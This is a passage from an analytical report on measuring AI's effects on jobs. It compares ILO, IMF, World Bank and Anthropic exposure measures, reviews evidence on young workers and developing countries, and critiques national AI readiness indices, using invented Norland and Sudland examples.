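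About a quarter of the world's workers are in one of the four gradients, and 3.3% are in gradient 4. In high-income countries, 9.6% of employed women are in gradient 4, compared with 3.5% of employed men. Most of the 13 occupations in gradient 4 are clerical, including typists and bookkeeping clerks.

Gradient 4 also includes financial analysts and web developers, and gradient 3 includes applications programmers, translators and investment advisers. These are mostly graduate jobs with much unstructured work, which raises θ. The IMF measure therefore tends to class them as likely winners, while the ILO index ranks them near the top for automation. Gmyrek and colleagues note that people in highly digital jobs are also good at finding new tasks for themselves. They discuss this ability in the text but leave it out of the score, whereas Pizzinelli and colleagues include something similar in θ.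 Leaving it out makes the ILO index the cleaner measure of exposure to harm, but a reader who sees only the gradient might think that web developers and typists have equally poor prospects.

### The World Bank's estimates

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* uses the ILO index to estimate how many jobs AI could automate or augment. In developing countries, AI could automate 4.5% of jobs and augment 16.2%. In high-income countries, it could automate 14.2% and augment 18.7%. The report follows *Disruption without Dividend*, by Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, in treating gradients 3 and 4 as jobs at risk of automation and gradients 1 and 2 as jobs that AI could augment. For every job at risk, there are 3.6 that AI could augment in developing countries and 1.3 in high-income countries.

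On this count, about 33% of jobs in high-income countries are exposed, far below the IMF's 60%. Most of the difference comes from how high a score an occupation needs to count as exposed, rather than from disagreement about AI. The four gradients cover about a quarter of occupations, while the IMF's median rule covers half. When the World Bank applied a median cutoff to the ILO index, the exposed share was close to the IMF's.

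The employment data also affect the estimates, but less. Using the same index and the ILO's model of world employment, Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues put 17.3% of jobs in high-income countries in the top two gradients, about three percentage points more than the World Bank.

The 16.2% figure should be treated with more caution than the 4.5%. In its press release, the World Bank describes it as the share of jobs whose productivity AI could "meaningfully" boost, but the ILO index doesn't measure productivity. The gain is inferred from the mix of tasks in gradient 1 and 2 jobs, some of which AI could automate and some of which it could not. Any gain also depends on whether workers have the equipment and internet access to use AI. The World Bank notes that its figures could also be too low because they leave out new tasks that AI might create.

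### How people use chatbots

Anthropic sorts conversations with Claude by what the user does. If an accountant pastes in receipts and asks for a finished expense report, the conversation counts as automation. If she drafts the report herself and asks Claude to check it or explain a tax rule, it counts as augmentation. Of the three methods, only this one uses actual behaviour instead of guesses about what AI might do.

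*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) describes an exposure measure based on Claude use in August 2025. Its makers wanted to lower the scores of tasks that people mostly do together with Claude, but most tasks split close to evenly between automation and augmentation. Augmenting queries outnumbered automating ones for only about 9% of tasks, and for many of those the difference was trivial. They adjusted just 223 tasks, cutting the estimated exposure from between 70% and 80% to 40%, because the split contained too little information to use for nearly all the others.

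Clear cases of augmentation are rare in other data too. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) ranks occupations by the share of all their tasks where technology only replaces labour, and by the share where it only assists. In low-income countries, replacement alone accounts for 78% of billing clerks' exposed tasks and 81% of tellers'. For database architects, who top the assistance ranking, assistance alone accounts for 13% of exposed tasks. AI matters for only about a tenth of the exposed tasks of billing clerks and tellers, and ordinary rule-based software could do most of the rest.

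Conversations also can't show what an employer does afterwards. Every conversation an analyst has with Claude might count as augmentation, and her firm might still decide it needs fewer analysts.

### When augmentation costs jobs

As with the Norland insurer's call-handling tool, an occupation keeps all its workers only if demand grows as fast as output per worker. Bank tellers are the standard example of demand growing fast enough. Cash machines spread through American banks in the 1990s and took over routine withdrawals. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and hired more tellers, who spent more of their time advising customers. Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues cite this case but warn that even partial automation could reduce employment in the higher gradients if those jobs do not take on new tasks. They add that the remaining tasks may make up a job that nobody wants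 to do, or could do for long.

This objection applies to all three methods, since none of them includes demand for what the worker produces. An augmentation score can show that a person will probably still be needed for part of the work. How many people will be needed depends on customer demand, so employment could grow in one occupation and shrink in another in the same gradient.

### Do the labels match what happened to jobs?

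Hampole and colleagues (2025) provide the best support for looking at both the mean and the spread of task exposure. In American data, they found that demand for workers fell as the mean exposure of their tasks rose. Among workers with the same mean, demand was higher when exposure was concentrated in a few tasks, because people could put their effort into the others. The ILO's rules assume this pattern. But the data cover 2010 to 2023, so they mostly reflect earlier kinds of AI.

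For chatbots, the most cited evidence comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), who used payroll records from ADP. Between late 2022 and 2025, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to less exposed workers of the same age. Older workers showed little difference by exposure. The result held after they accounted for conditions at each firm. The decline was larger in occupations where AI tends to automate work than in those where it tends to augment it.

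In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026), Frank and colleagues found that unemployment risk in exposed occupations started to rise before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The results were similar when they replaced their exposure scores with Anthropic's automation shares, and when they used its augmentation shares instead. This is evidence against reading the two shares as harm and benefit, because unemployment risk should have looked different for each if they measured those things.

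A Brookings review describes two more studies that cast doubt on AI as a simple explanation. Iscenko and Millet (2026) found that job postings in exposed occupations began falling in 2022, again before ChatGPT, around the time interest rates rose. Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025) used the US government's household survey and found that unemployment had risen less in the more exposed occupations, a result that broadly held across several exposure measures. Exposed occupations also differ from others in how much firms over-hired during the pandemic and how easily people can work from home, and either could explain part of the trend.

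These findings don't all conflict. A small group of young workers can be harmed while unemployment across all exposed occupations barely changes, and the household survey has too few respondents to give reliable estimates for narrow age groups. Comparing workers within the same firm, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues did, rules out the explanation that exposed firms were simply doing badly, but not the possibility that higher interest rates hurt junior programmers more than junior nurses. So there is decent evidence that automation exposure has hurt some young workers, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

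Freelance work should show any effect of AI early, because clients can stop hiring at any time. Teutloff and colleagues (2025) found that after ChatGPT's launch, demand fell sharply for freelance writers and translators, whose work it can easily replace. Demand grew only for work that AI complements or hardly affects.

The effects also differ between countries. The World Bank reports a study of online job postings in 84 economies from 2021 to 2025. After ChatGPT's release, postings for jobs that AI can readily replace fell in high-income countries, but the fall in other countries was much smaller and not statistically significant. Developing countries have still had some losses. In South Asia, monthly listings fell by about 20% for white-collar occupations that were both highly exposed and easy to replace with AI, while the fall linked to exposure alone was 1.6% across the region's firms.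 The two estimates aren't strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that a score that ignores replaceability can miss where the losses are.

Good evidence for the augmentation label is harder to find. The freelance study is the clearest sign that workers whom AI complements have gained. Most of the other studies show that these workers lost less, which is a weaker result than governments imply when they call them beneficiaries.

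### Predicting who adopts AI

AI can't help or harm a worker much until somebody uses it. *Beyond Exposure* (Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues, 2026) compared the main exposure scores with German employees' reports of their own AI use and found only a weak relationship. They argue that exposure measures whether AI *can* do a task, whereas a firm cares whether AI is the cheaper way to do it.

Suppose a firm in Norland can use an AI tool that processes 40 forms an hour and costs €20 an hour to run and supervise, which is two forms per euro. One clerk processes 30 forms an hour for €12, or 2.5 forms per euro. Another processes 20 forms an hour for €16, or 1.25 forms per euro. The clerks' tasks are equally exposed, and the tool is faster than both clerks, but the firm saves money only by using it in place of the second.

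Lindenlaub and colleagues built an index on this principle from workers' productivity relative to their pay and the cost of using AI for each task. It accounts for almost 60% of the variation in AI adoption between occupations, compared with 14% for exposure alone. The two measures differ substantially for about 30% of workers.

The comparison somewhat overstates the new index's advantage. Lindenlaub and colleagues could not observe the cost of using AI directly, so they inferred it from which tasks people already use AI for, and then used the result to explain adoption. The data also come from a single rich country. Even so, the 14% is a serious problem for anyone who treats an exposure score as a forecast, because it means that most of the differences in who uses AI come from something else. Even a better forecast of adoption would not show whether workers benefit or are harmed, since the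 firm that replaces the second clerk and the firm that gives her the tool have both adopted AI.

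## Why the digital divide blocks gains more than losses

In poorer countries, many of the people AI might help are not online. The World Bank estimates that AI could augment 16.2% of jobs in developing countries and automate 4.5%, but these figures include people without internet access. *Disruption without Dividend?* (2026), a joint ILO and World Bank paper by Gmyrek and colleagues, examines internet access in each group. Workers in jobs that AI could automate are usually online, even in low-income countries, and their connections are good enough for AI to displace them. Workers in jobs that AI could augment often lack the connection they would need to benefit. Developing countries may therefore experience the disruption sooner than the productivity gains.

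### Counting who is online

The calculation starts from the ILO index and its four gradients. The exposure estimates cover 135 countries, which account for around two thirds of the world's employment, according to Dawn's *Study highlights uneven global impact of generative artificial intelligence on jobs* (2026). Many of these countries have employment figures only for broad groups of occupations, which are too coarse for the index. For them, Gmyrek and colleagues used average scores from the most similar country with detailed data, judging similarity by income per person, internet use and other factors.

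The internet adjustment requires survey data on individual workers, so it covers only countries that have it. Some of those surveys, mainly from Latin America, West Africa and the richer countries in the OECD's survey of adult skills, record internet access. Others don't, including the ones for India, Pakistan, Bangladesh and Ethiopia. Gmyrek and colleagues filled the gap with a logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, which predicts whether a worker is online from the worker's characteristics. They fitted it on the countries that record access, using a lasso penalty to drop characteristics that add little to the prediction, then estimated each worker's probability of being online in the countries that don't. If the model gives a Zambian shopkeeper a 30% chance of being online, she counts in effect as 0.3 of a connected worker and 0.7 of an unconnected one.

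They then split the exposed jobs in each country into connected and unconnected ones. In an invented example, AI could augment 100,000 jobs and automate 20,000 in Sudland, a poorer neighbour of Norland. Only 20% of workers in the jobs AI could augment are online, compared with 70% in the jobs it could automate. Sudland's government is considering a broadband programme that would raise those shares to 60% and 95%.

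| | Jobs AI could augment | Jobs AI could automate |
|---|---|---|
| All exposed jobs | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| Worker online today | 20,000 | 14,000 |
| Worker online after the programme | 60,000 | 19,000 |

*Invented figures for Sudland.*

On paper, Sudland has five jobs that could gain for every job at risk. Counting only workers who are online today, it has 1.4.

The gap most likely comes from where the work is done. Even in poor countries, people who handle text and figures all day tend to work in offices with computers. Jobs where AI could help with a few tasks are spread much more widely, including in places with poor internet connections or none.

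A 2024 ILO and World Bank study of Latin America found something similar. According to *Cheaper AI, More Informality* (2026), it estimated that generative AI could affect 26% to 38% of the region's jobs, while only 2% to 5% faced a serious risk of automation. Workers without adequate digital access held about 17 million of the jobs that could become more productive.

### One variable, two effects

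The table also shows why connectivity is hard to score. Sudland's broadband programme would connect 40,000 more workers whom AI could help and 5,000 more whom it could replace. Connectivity is part of a country's capacity to benefit, but it also helps determine how much of the country's exposure to harm becomes actual harm.

An index that added points for broadband would show the programme as pure improvement and leave out the 5,000 clerks. An index of vulnerability to AI that added points for being online would leave out the 40,000 instead. A smaller weight doesn't solve the problem, because any single weight moves the score in one direction. Connectivity has to be included in both the estimate of gains and the estimate of losses, and the two estimates have to be kept separate.

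There is still a good case for connecting Sudland. The programme would raise the number of connected jobs that could gain for every connected job at risk from 1.4 to about 3.2. But a finance minister who sees only the higher readiness score has no reason to set aside money for the extra clerks at risk.

The evidence so far is consistent with AI adoption affecting both gains and losses. The World Bank argues that lower adoption in low- and middle-income countries has meant fewer job losses there and also fewer new jobs. In the first half of 2025, online job advertisements in high-income countries were over five times as likely to ask for AI skills as those in middle-income countries.

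### The same job title, different work

Workers in rich and poor countries differ in the work they do as well as in their internet access, but most exposure indices assume that an occupation involves the same work everywhere. An accountant in a rich country may spend the day on spreadsheets and forecasts, while one in a poor country may copy receipts into a ledger by hand. AI could speed up much of the first accountant's day but little of the second's.

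Gmyrek and colleagues tested how much this matters with two skills surveys that ask workers what they do on the job. One is the OECD's, and the other is STEP, a World Bank survey of low- and middle-income countries. They measured how much people use computers, do routine manual work, do non-routine analytical work, and deal with other people. They then fitted a curve linking these measures to occupations' exposure scores, and used it to predict scores for each country from the work people there report.

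Workers in developing countries do much less of the analytical work that generative AI is best at, even in occupations that the index rates as highly exposed. Standard scores therefore overstate AI's impact in those countries. Correcting for this can lower the counts of both jobs at risk and jobs that could gain, which makes poorer countries look less affected by AI overall.

Lewandowski, Madoń and Park (2025), in *Workers' Exposure to AI Across Development Stages*, reached the same conclusion with a different exposure index. They started from the ability-based scores of Felten, Raj and Seamans. Using American data, they found which of 18 survey questions best predict the abilities that O\*NET lists for a job. The questions include how often a person reads professional journals, uses a spreadsheet or gives presentations. Their scores had a correlation of 0.91 with the originals across American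 occupations. They then scored individual workers in 53 countries from their answers and predicted scores for 55 more countries.

Average exposure in the least developed countries was about 0.5 standard deviations below the American average when each occupation had a single score, and 0.8 below when scores were based on the tasks people do. Differences in tasks within the same occupation accounted for 78% of the variation between countries and differences in the mix of occupations for 31%, with an overlap of minus 9%. Using task-based scores made the largest correction for managers, professionals and technicians in poorer countries, whose job titles are the ones AI is expected to affect most.

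This is a partial check, since both studies rely largely on the same surveys. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the research, points out that the STEP surveys date from the early 2010s, so their picture of work in poorer countries may be out of date. They also sampled only towns and cities. Lewandowski and colleagues found that exposure rose between the early or middle 2010s and the early 2020s in 12 of the 13 rich countries they could follow, mostly because more people used computers at work. If the same has happened in poorer countries, the correction is now too large.

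AI use on phones makes the problem worse. In a 2026 World Bank survey, 21% of Nigerian firms that kept mainly handwritten records were using AI in some form, mostly chatbots on a mobile phone. People in those firms would score as barely exposed on a 2012 questionnaire about e-mail and spreadsheets.

A more basic difficulty is that the correction brings capacity back into the exposure score. Lewandowski and colleagues found that the share of workers who use computers explains between 24% and 45% of the differences in exposure between countries, depending on how they measured development, while education and literacy explain about 17%. Countries also need computer use and literacy to benefit from AI. The predictions for the 55 countries without surveys use income per person, university enrolment, internet use and a published index of digital readiness. More exposed countries will score higher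 on a readiness index, partly because both measures use some of the same data.

Adjusting exposure scores for computer use is still worthwhile. An accountant in Sudland who keeps a paper ledger is less exposed than one who uses a spreadsheet, and a score that ignores this is wrong. But the adjusted score describes exposure at today's level of technology, and it will rise when the accountant switches to a spreadsheet. The adjustment also overlaps with the one for internet access, because workers without a connection do fewer tasks on a computer. Applying both to the same jobs would count the lack of a computer twice.

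### Whose connection matters

The internet adjustment uses household survey data, so it describes the worker's own access. Displacement usually depends on the employer, so workers can lose their jobs without being online. A billing clerk with no internet at home can lose her job when head office buys software that reads invoices, and a typist in Sudland can lose hers when a client in Norland stops sending work abroad.

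Some evidence for this comes from South Asia, where the World Bank found that the fall in hiring linked to generative AI was larger at firms with global connections than at local ones. Multinationals can easily move automated work across borders, and local firms may also have been slower to adopt AI. Counting only connected workers therefore understates the number of jobs at risk. The asymmetry is also stronger, because lacking a home connection does more to keep a worker from using AI herself than to protect her from displacement.

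Surveys of firms show a smaller gap between countries than surveys of people do. On average, about 20% of firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand had recently used an AI chatbot, compared with 34% in the United States. For AI agents and automated workflows, which are closer to replacing labour, the figures were 10% and 24%. The firms surveyed were formal and had at least five workers, though, and none of the six countries is among the poorest. In low-income and lower-middle-income countries, almost 90% of workers are in businesses with fewer than ten people, so a typical worker there has no head office that could buy AI software.

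Being online also predicts gains less well than the split into online and offline jobs suggests. By April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had used ChatGPT, compared with 0.7% in low-income countries. The gap in use is 36 to 1, while the gap in exposure is about 3 to 1. Everyone in this comparison is online, so lack of internet access can't explain the difference. The data count internet addresses, which overstates use in rich countries, where one person often has several devices. But even if every user in rich countries was counted three times, the gap would be 12 to 1.

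The number of connected workers in jobs that AI could augment is better read as an upper limit on how many could gain soon, and the real number may be far lower. Some people who use AI gain nothing. In Kenya, researchers gave small business owners an AI mentor that answered business questions. Owners whose businesses were already doing well improved their results, while those who had been struggling did worse than before, mainly because they were more likely to follow generic advice that didn't suit their business. An extra year of schooling or some basic business training might have helped them more than faster internet.

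### Have the losses come sooner?

*Disruption without Dividend?* forecasts that harm will reach poorer countries before the benefits do. The job data don't show this yet. In the comparison of 84 economies, advertisements for replaceable jobs fell clearly only in the high-income ones, which suggests that low adoption has so far held back losses as well as gains. It is hard to tell which it has held back more, because researchers have counted job advertisements in many countries but have far less evidence on how AI has affected workers' productivity in poor ones.

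Losing a few jobs can do a lot of damage where good jobs are scarce. Information technology, finance and professional services provided 2% of Kenya's jobs between 2006 and 2019 but 19% of its growth. The World Bank is especially concerned about Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, which have built up service exports in a region where youth unemployment in some countries exceeds 25% to 30%. A national average of connected and unconnected jobs would barely change if a sector with 2% of jobs collapsed.

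Some of the most important countries have the thinnest data. Gmyrek and colleagues estimated India's internet access with the prediction model, which they could fit only on data from other countries, mostly in Latin America, West Africa and the rich world. India may well resemble those countries, but it has so many workers that a modest error in its estimate could shift the total for all developing countries by millions of jobs.

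The national data do not cover China, and the only Chinese survey included is a skills survey from the province of Yunnan. China would be a useful test because it is a middle-income country where, Lewandowski and colleagues estimate, 58% of workers use a computer, compared with 75% in the United States. If the argument is right, displacement should already be visible there. The World Bank cites a study of Chinese job advertisements from 2018 to 2024 that found losses from generative AI. The losses fell most heavily on entry-level, well-paid and highly educated workers, especially in larger and richer cities.

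## What national readiness indices contain

The gains from AI depend on connections, equipment and skills, and governments that want to measure these often use a readiness index. The IMF's AI Preparedness Index is the easiest to examine because the IMF has published every indicator with a reason for each. Most of the 29 indicators describe how well a country could use AI, and only two are mainly about people who lose their work.

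### Inside the IMF's index

The IMF's note *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)* explains how the index scores 174 economies on four dimensions: digital infrastructure, human capital (including education and labour market policy), innovation and economic integration (including openness to trade and capital), and regulation and ethics. The indicators come from eight institutions, including the World Bank, the ILO and the World Economic Forum. Some are counts, such as broadband subscriptions per 100 people, while others come from opinion surveys, such as how well a country's laws adapt to digital businesses.

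The IMF first rescales each indicator, so that the country with the lowest figure gets 0 and the country with the highest gets 1:

rescaled value = (x − x_min) / (x_max − x_min)

Suppose Norland has 40 fixed broadband subscriptions per 100 people, and the figures elsewhere run from 0 to 50. Norland's figure, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is 0.8. The IMF averages the rescaled values within each dimension and then averages the four dimensions. The result is relative, so if the leading country went from 50 subscriptions to 60, Norland's value would fall to 0.67 even if its own subscriptions stayed the same.

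The table sorts the indicators by what they do for a country, mostly following the IMF's own reasons for including them.

| What the indicators mainly do | Indicators | Number | Share of the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help a country use AI | All ten on digital infrastructure; all six on innovation and economic integration; science and technology graduates (two); wage flexibility; link between pay and productivity; laws that adapt to digital business | 21 | 71.6% |
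| Protect people who lose work | Retraining and job matching; social protection coverage | 2 | 4.5% |
| Both | Schooling; education spending; quality of graduates; digital skills; movement of workers within the country; effective and accountable government | 6 | 23.9% |

*The IMF's 29 indicators. The shares assume that each indicator counts equally within its dimension.*

Some of these placements are debatable. Mobile payments, for example, could help a government get money to laid-off workers quickly. But even if all six indicators in the bottom row counted as protection, more than 70% of the index would still be about using AI.

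The IMF makes much the same distinction. In its notes on the labour market indicators, it says that flexible wages help drive adoption, while retraining and social protection "can mitigate the potential downsides". It then averages all the indicators. Wage flexibility may even work against protection. A country scores higher when individual firms set wages, yet the IMF acknowledges that centralised bargaining could help promote retraining and protect workers' rights. If Norland's unions won a national agreement that gave bank clerks a right to retraining, the country's wage flexibility score could fall.

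The two protective indicators are also limited. Social protection coverage is the percentage of people covered by some scheme, regardless of how much the scheme pays or for how long. Norland's short, low benefits would score the same as a year of generous benefits that covered the same number of people. The retraining indicator comes from a World Economic Forum opinion survey, and the data the IMF links to cover 2017 to 2019.

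Going from the lowest social protection coverage in the world to the highest would raise a country's overall score on the IMF's AI Preparedness Index by only about 0.023. That is less than the gap between Singapore, at 0.80, and the United States, at 0.77. IndiaAI's *IMF's new AI Preparedness Index tracks 174 economies including India* lists both scores among the highest.

To check the averaging, the IMF also combined the indicators with principal component analysis, a statistical method that derives weights from how the indicators vary together, and got equivalent results. This is good evidence that the scores don't depend on equal weighting, but not that the indicators measure a single thing. If rich countries have both more broadband and wider social protection, almost any weights will rank them highest. The check also doesn't compare the index with how many people use AI or how laid-off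 workers fare.

The IMF last revised the index on December 23, 2024. It withdrew the scores of nine economies, including Taiwan and Uzbekistan, because it had less than a quarter of the data for one of their dimensions. The remaining scores describe 2023, but the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, still charts them in an appendix that cites research from 2026. The age of the scores matters little for schooling, which changes slowly. It matters more for digital skills and digital business laws, which many governments have worked on since ChatGPT came out.

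The IMF also advises against using the index to rank countries, because several of its indicators are based on opinions. Most readers have nonetheless seen the rankings, including the one that puts Singapore first.

### Oxford, Stanford and BCG

The Government AI Readiness Index, published by the British consultancy Oxford Insights, measures governments' own ability to use AI. Levy Yeyati (2025), in *Are we ready for AI?*, a comparison of the main indices, describes it as covering 183 countries. It assesses whether governments have rules on managing data, purchasing systems that can handle AI contracts, and civil servants who understand the basics. These mainly help governments use AI in public services, so they belong to capacity to benefit. They could also help with adjustment, since a government with good data can find and pay people who have lost their jobs. The eighth edition, *Government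 AI Readiness Index* (2026), which covers 2025, has an updated central question, so Levy Yeyati's description of earlier editions may not fit it.

Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool mostly measures AI production. According to Levy Yeyati, it compares 36 countries on research output, notable AI models and research into responsible AI. A country can score well with a few strong universities and laboratories, even if its hospitals and small firms barely use AI. The 2024 edition included no Latin American country.

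*The AI Maturity Matrix* (Schwaerzler, Carrasco et al., 2024), published by BCG, appears at first to make the separation that the other indices lack, because it plots 73 economies with readiness on one axis and exposure on the other. It describes readiness as the ability to pursue growth from AI and to reduce its risks, and measures it with 33 indicators in six dimensions.

| Dimension | Weight | What BCG counts |
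|---|---|---|
| Ambition | 10% | A national AI strategy; a government body for AI |
| Skills | 25% | AI specialists on LinkedIn; leading programmers; winners of data science contests |
| Policy and regulation | 10% | Quality of regulation and government; data rules; economic freedom; AI and democratic values |
| Investment | 15% | Funding and value of AI companies; venture capital; trade in technology; software spending |
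| Research and innovation | 15% | AI papers, patents and startups; top universities |
| Ecosystem | 25% | Data centres; cloud spending; broadband; electricity prices; online public services |

*BCG's readiness dimensions in the 2024 edition.*

None of the 33 indicators covers unemployment insurance, retraining or any other help for displaced workers. The number of Kaggle Grandmasters, the top rank on a website that runs data science contests, makes up 8% of the total score. Schwaerzler and colleagues nevertheless conclude that most economies "are not ready for AI disruption", because more than 70% of them score below the halfway mark in categories such as skills and research. A country could be very well prepared to support displaced workers and still score below that mark because it has few contest winners and patents. They also advise Greece and Bulgaria to raise their readiness through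 education and retraining, but retraining would improve their scores only indirectly, for instance if the workers later listed AI skills on LinkedIn.

The BCG index has a different problem as a measure of capacity to benefit. At least 40% of its weight comes from national totals, such as the number of AI startups, patents and data centres, which favour big countries. India ranked 72nd on the IMF index, whose indicators are mostly rates and shares, but BCG rated its readiness high enough to group it with several high-income economies. Much of the difference between the two results is probably due to India's size.

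The exposure axis has little in common with the occupational scores of the earlier sections. BCG rates 26 sectors with four sources:

- a survey that asks executives whether AI is one of their top three challenges (30%)
- how often and how deeply companies discuss AI in their calls with investors (30%)
- the number of vacancies for AI jobs on LinkedIn (30%)
- chatbots' own ratings of how far AI could disrupt each sector (10%)

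The measure then weights each sector by its share of the economy. A sector whose companies talk about AI and hire AI specialists counts as highly exposed, so the measure comes close to tracking early adoption. Schwaerzler and colleagues say exposure can be good or bad for a sector. They also note that the method leaves out outsourcing and workers abroad, which may make India look less exposed than it is.

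Luxembourg, Hong Kong and Singapore were the most exposed economies in BCG's report, and BCG's 2024 press release called them "Among the World's Most Vulnerable to AI Disruption". The report said only that they were among the most exposed, and it placed Singapore among the five "AI pioneers", the best-prepared group. Elsewhere, the report uses "vulnerable" for economies with high exposure and low readiness, such as Cyprus and Malta. This resembles the careful definition of vulnerability, except that it considers the ability to adopt AI instead of the ability to recover from it. BCG therefore tells these economies to speed up adoption as well as reduce the risks, but if much of their exposure consists of clerical work, faster adoption could make the job losses come sooner.

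The October 2026 edition has the same gap. It covers more than 75 economies and again uses 33 indicators in the same six dimensions (Gibson, 2026, *Africa moves from AI ambition to action*). Eight economies have moved up a tier since 2024, and Japan and South Korea have reached the top tier. Nigeria's rise reflects progress in innovation, investment and AI for African languages, but this progress does not show what would happen to a Nigerian bank clerk who lost her job.

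In 2024, BCG stressed that most economies were unprepared. The headline of its 2026 announcement, *Execution, Not Ambition, Now Separates AI Economies*, is about how fast governments act. *Financial services faces highest AI exposure of any sector, BCG finds* (Randall, 2026) reports that BCG still warns of harm, expecting simultaneous pressure on tax bases, education systems and safety nets if AI reshapes work faster than economies adapt. None of the index's six dimensions measures whether a country's safety net could withstand that pressure.

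### Do the indices agree?

Levy Yeyati distinguishes between the capacity to adopt AI, which he calls readiness, and the capacity to adapt to it, which he calls preparedness. These correspond closely to capacity to benefit and adaptive capacity. Readiness requires science graduates, AI researchers, an AI strategy and a data law, while preparedness requires retraining, support for displaced workers, and regulators who can change rules quickly and enforce them. He points out that a country with excellent digital infrastructure could have rigid labour markets and weak social protection. Norland, which has fast broadband and three months of benefits, is close to that case.

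He then compared the scores that different indices give to the same countries. Across five of them (Oxford, Stanford, the IMF, the OECD's Going Digital data and an index from Tortoise Media), the average correlation was 0.47, where 1 means that two indices move together perfectly. Adding two newer indices, on AI governance and responsible AI, lowered the average to 0.33. The Inter-American Development Bank's edition of the study, *Are We Ready for AI?* (2026), repeats both figures.

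The correlations vary widely between pairs of indices. The Tortoise and Stanford indices, which both measure the strength of AI industries and research, correlate at 0.88. The IMF and Stanford indices correlate at 0.32, and Tortoise and the OECD at 0.05, which is almost no relationship. Even the parts of the indices meant to measure innovation and research agree only moderately, with an average correlation of 0.58. India's rank varies by 61 places depending on the index, and the United States' rank by four.

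The highest correlation, 0.93, is between Oxford's readiness index and the IMF's preparedness index. Levy Yeyati nevertheless says they measure different things. He describes Oxford's index as a test of whether a government could put AI to work now, and the IMF's as a test of resilience, focused on social protection, flexible labour markets and adaptable regulation. He thinks they correlate because competent governments also tend to have resilient institutions.

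A simpler explanation is that the IMF index mostly measures adoption too. The IMF says so in its method note, and only two of the index's 29 indicators are mainly protective. The index covers broadband, graduates, trade and government quality, much of which would also help a ministry introduce AI, although the word "preparedness" suggests a measure of how well a country would cope. If so, the 0.93 is very weak evidence of whether countries that are good at adopting AI are also good at looking after displaced workers. Testing that would require comparing an index of adoption with one made only of protective indicators.

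Levy Yeyati's figures also need some caution because, as he acknowledges, the indices cover different countries. The IMF and Oxford scores span nearly the whole world, from the poorest to the richest, and a wide range tends to raise a correlation. Stanford's 36 countries are much more alike, which tends to lower it. Some of the disagreement between indices therefore comes from the choice of countries.

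There are also signs of errors in the data. The notes to one chart list 308 countries for the IMF index and 364 for Oxford's, far more than either index covers, so some countries probably appear more than once. One passage puts Latin America at only 14% of the global benchmark for preparedness, but the chart shows it at 55 points against a global average of 61. If the correlations use the same data, their exact values could be off. The broad pattern is more believable because it fits what the indices contain, with closer agreement between indices that count similar things. The 0.93 correlation also uses Oxford's older edition, from before the central question changed.

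Levy Yeyati worries that governments will "invest for the index" instead of for their citizens. Saudi Arabia's 2024 strategy for data and AI includes the goal of ranking among the top 15 countries in AI. Several Latin American governments have published AI strategies, often in English, with almost no budget, though he calls this evidence anecdotal. BCG's scoring shows how the incentive could work. In the 2024 edition, an economy earned 5 points out of 100 for publishing a national AI strategy and another 5 for setting up a government body for AI, but none for better unemployment insurance. The least-prepared group of economies averaged only about 20 points. Levy Yeyati proposes an adaptive scorecard that would put social resilience on a separate track.

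### How the IMF turns exposure into growth

Because the Preparedness Index measures the conditions for adoption, economists can use it to forecast growth. Cerutti and colleagues did this for the IMF. They started with a benchmark estimate of how much AI would raise a country's total factor productivity, the output that an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. They then scaled the estimate for each region of the world:

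region's gain = benchmark gain × (region's preparedness × region's exposure) / (benchmark country's preparedness × benchmark country's exposure) × region's access

Preparedness is the IMF index. Exposure is the share of workers above the IMF's median cutoff. Access represents the availability of chips, data and computing power. It equals 1 for all countries in the main scenarios, but falls to 0.5 for low-income countries and emerging markets other than China in a scenario where they can't get enough of these.

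In construction and most services, for example, about 67% of American workers are highly exposed, compared with 47% of workers in low-income countries. Preparedness is 0.77 in the United States and 0.35 in low-income countries. Multiplying exposure by preparedness gives 0.52 for the United States and 0.16 for low-income countries, so the productivity gain in low-income countries is about 32% of the American one. With access at 0.5, that share drops to 16%.

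If low-income countries raised their preparedness to the American level, their gain would still be only 70% of the American one, because fewer of their workers are exposed. This helps explain why Cerutti and colleagues find that better preparedness narrows the gap between rich and poor countries without closing it. China falls near the middle for a similar reason. It is well prepared, but it has more manufacturing and therefore lower exposure, which the formula counts as a disadvantage.

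In this model, higher exposure always means more growth. The formula leaves out the IMF's own complementarity score, so three million clerks would raise Norland's projected gains by the same amount as three million lawyers.

The model can't measure the harm either. Cerutti and colleagues say that it has no explicit unemployment, doesn't follow people who leave the labour force, and doesn't distinguish replacing workers from making them more productive. They also leave out inequality within countries. This is a reasonable choice for a paper about differences in growth between countries. Their main results, a rise in world output of 1.3% or almost 4% over ten years depending on the benchmark, are estimates of total output, which can grow while many workers become worse off.

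Social protection coverage is one of the Preparedness Index's indicators, so it feeds into the productivity forecast. If a country with a preparedness score of 0.35 went from the world's lowest coverage to the highest, its projected productivity gain would rise by about 6%, even though the model contains no unemployed people for the extra coverage to help. Better coverage might speed up adoption, for example if workers resist new software less when they have less to lose. But the formula assumes this effect, and assumes it is as large as that of an equal improvement in digital skills.

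### The publishers' case

The publishers have a good argument for keeping everything together, because the same institutions often support both adoption and adjustment. Suppose Norland's employment office has accurate digital records and competent staff. It could use AI to match people to vacancies and also pay benefits on time when a bank closes its back office. The IMF includes movement between regions in its index because AI will change where workers are needed. A clerk who can move easily is useful to a growing firm and safer when her own firm shrinks. Cerutti and colleagues add that in earlier waves of technology, a country's ability to benefit depended heavily on its existing institutions and economic structure.

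The IMF also says that preparedness is hard to measure because nobody yet knows which institutions are needed for AI use across an entire economy. It notes that no international statistical standard exists for such an index, and that its own index probably misses some relevant aspects. A careful user would therefore treat the score as a rough guide to where a country could improve.

The argument from shared institutions works well for the six indicators that serve both purposes, but badly for the other 23, since telephone lines and patents do very little for a laid-off typist. Countries with good infrastructure may usually have good safety nets too, but a government needs to know whether its own country is an exception.

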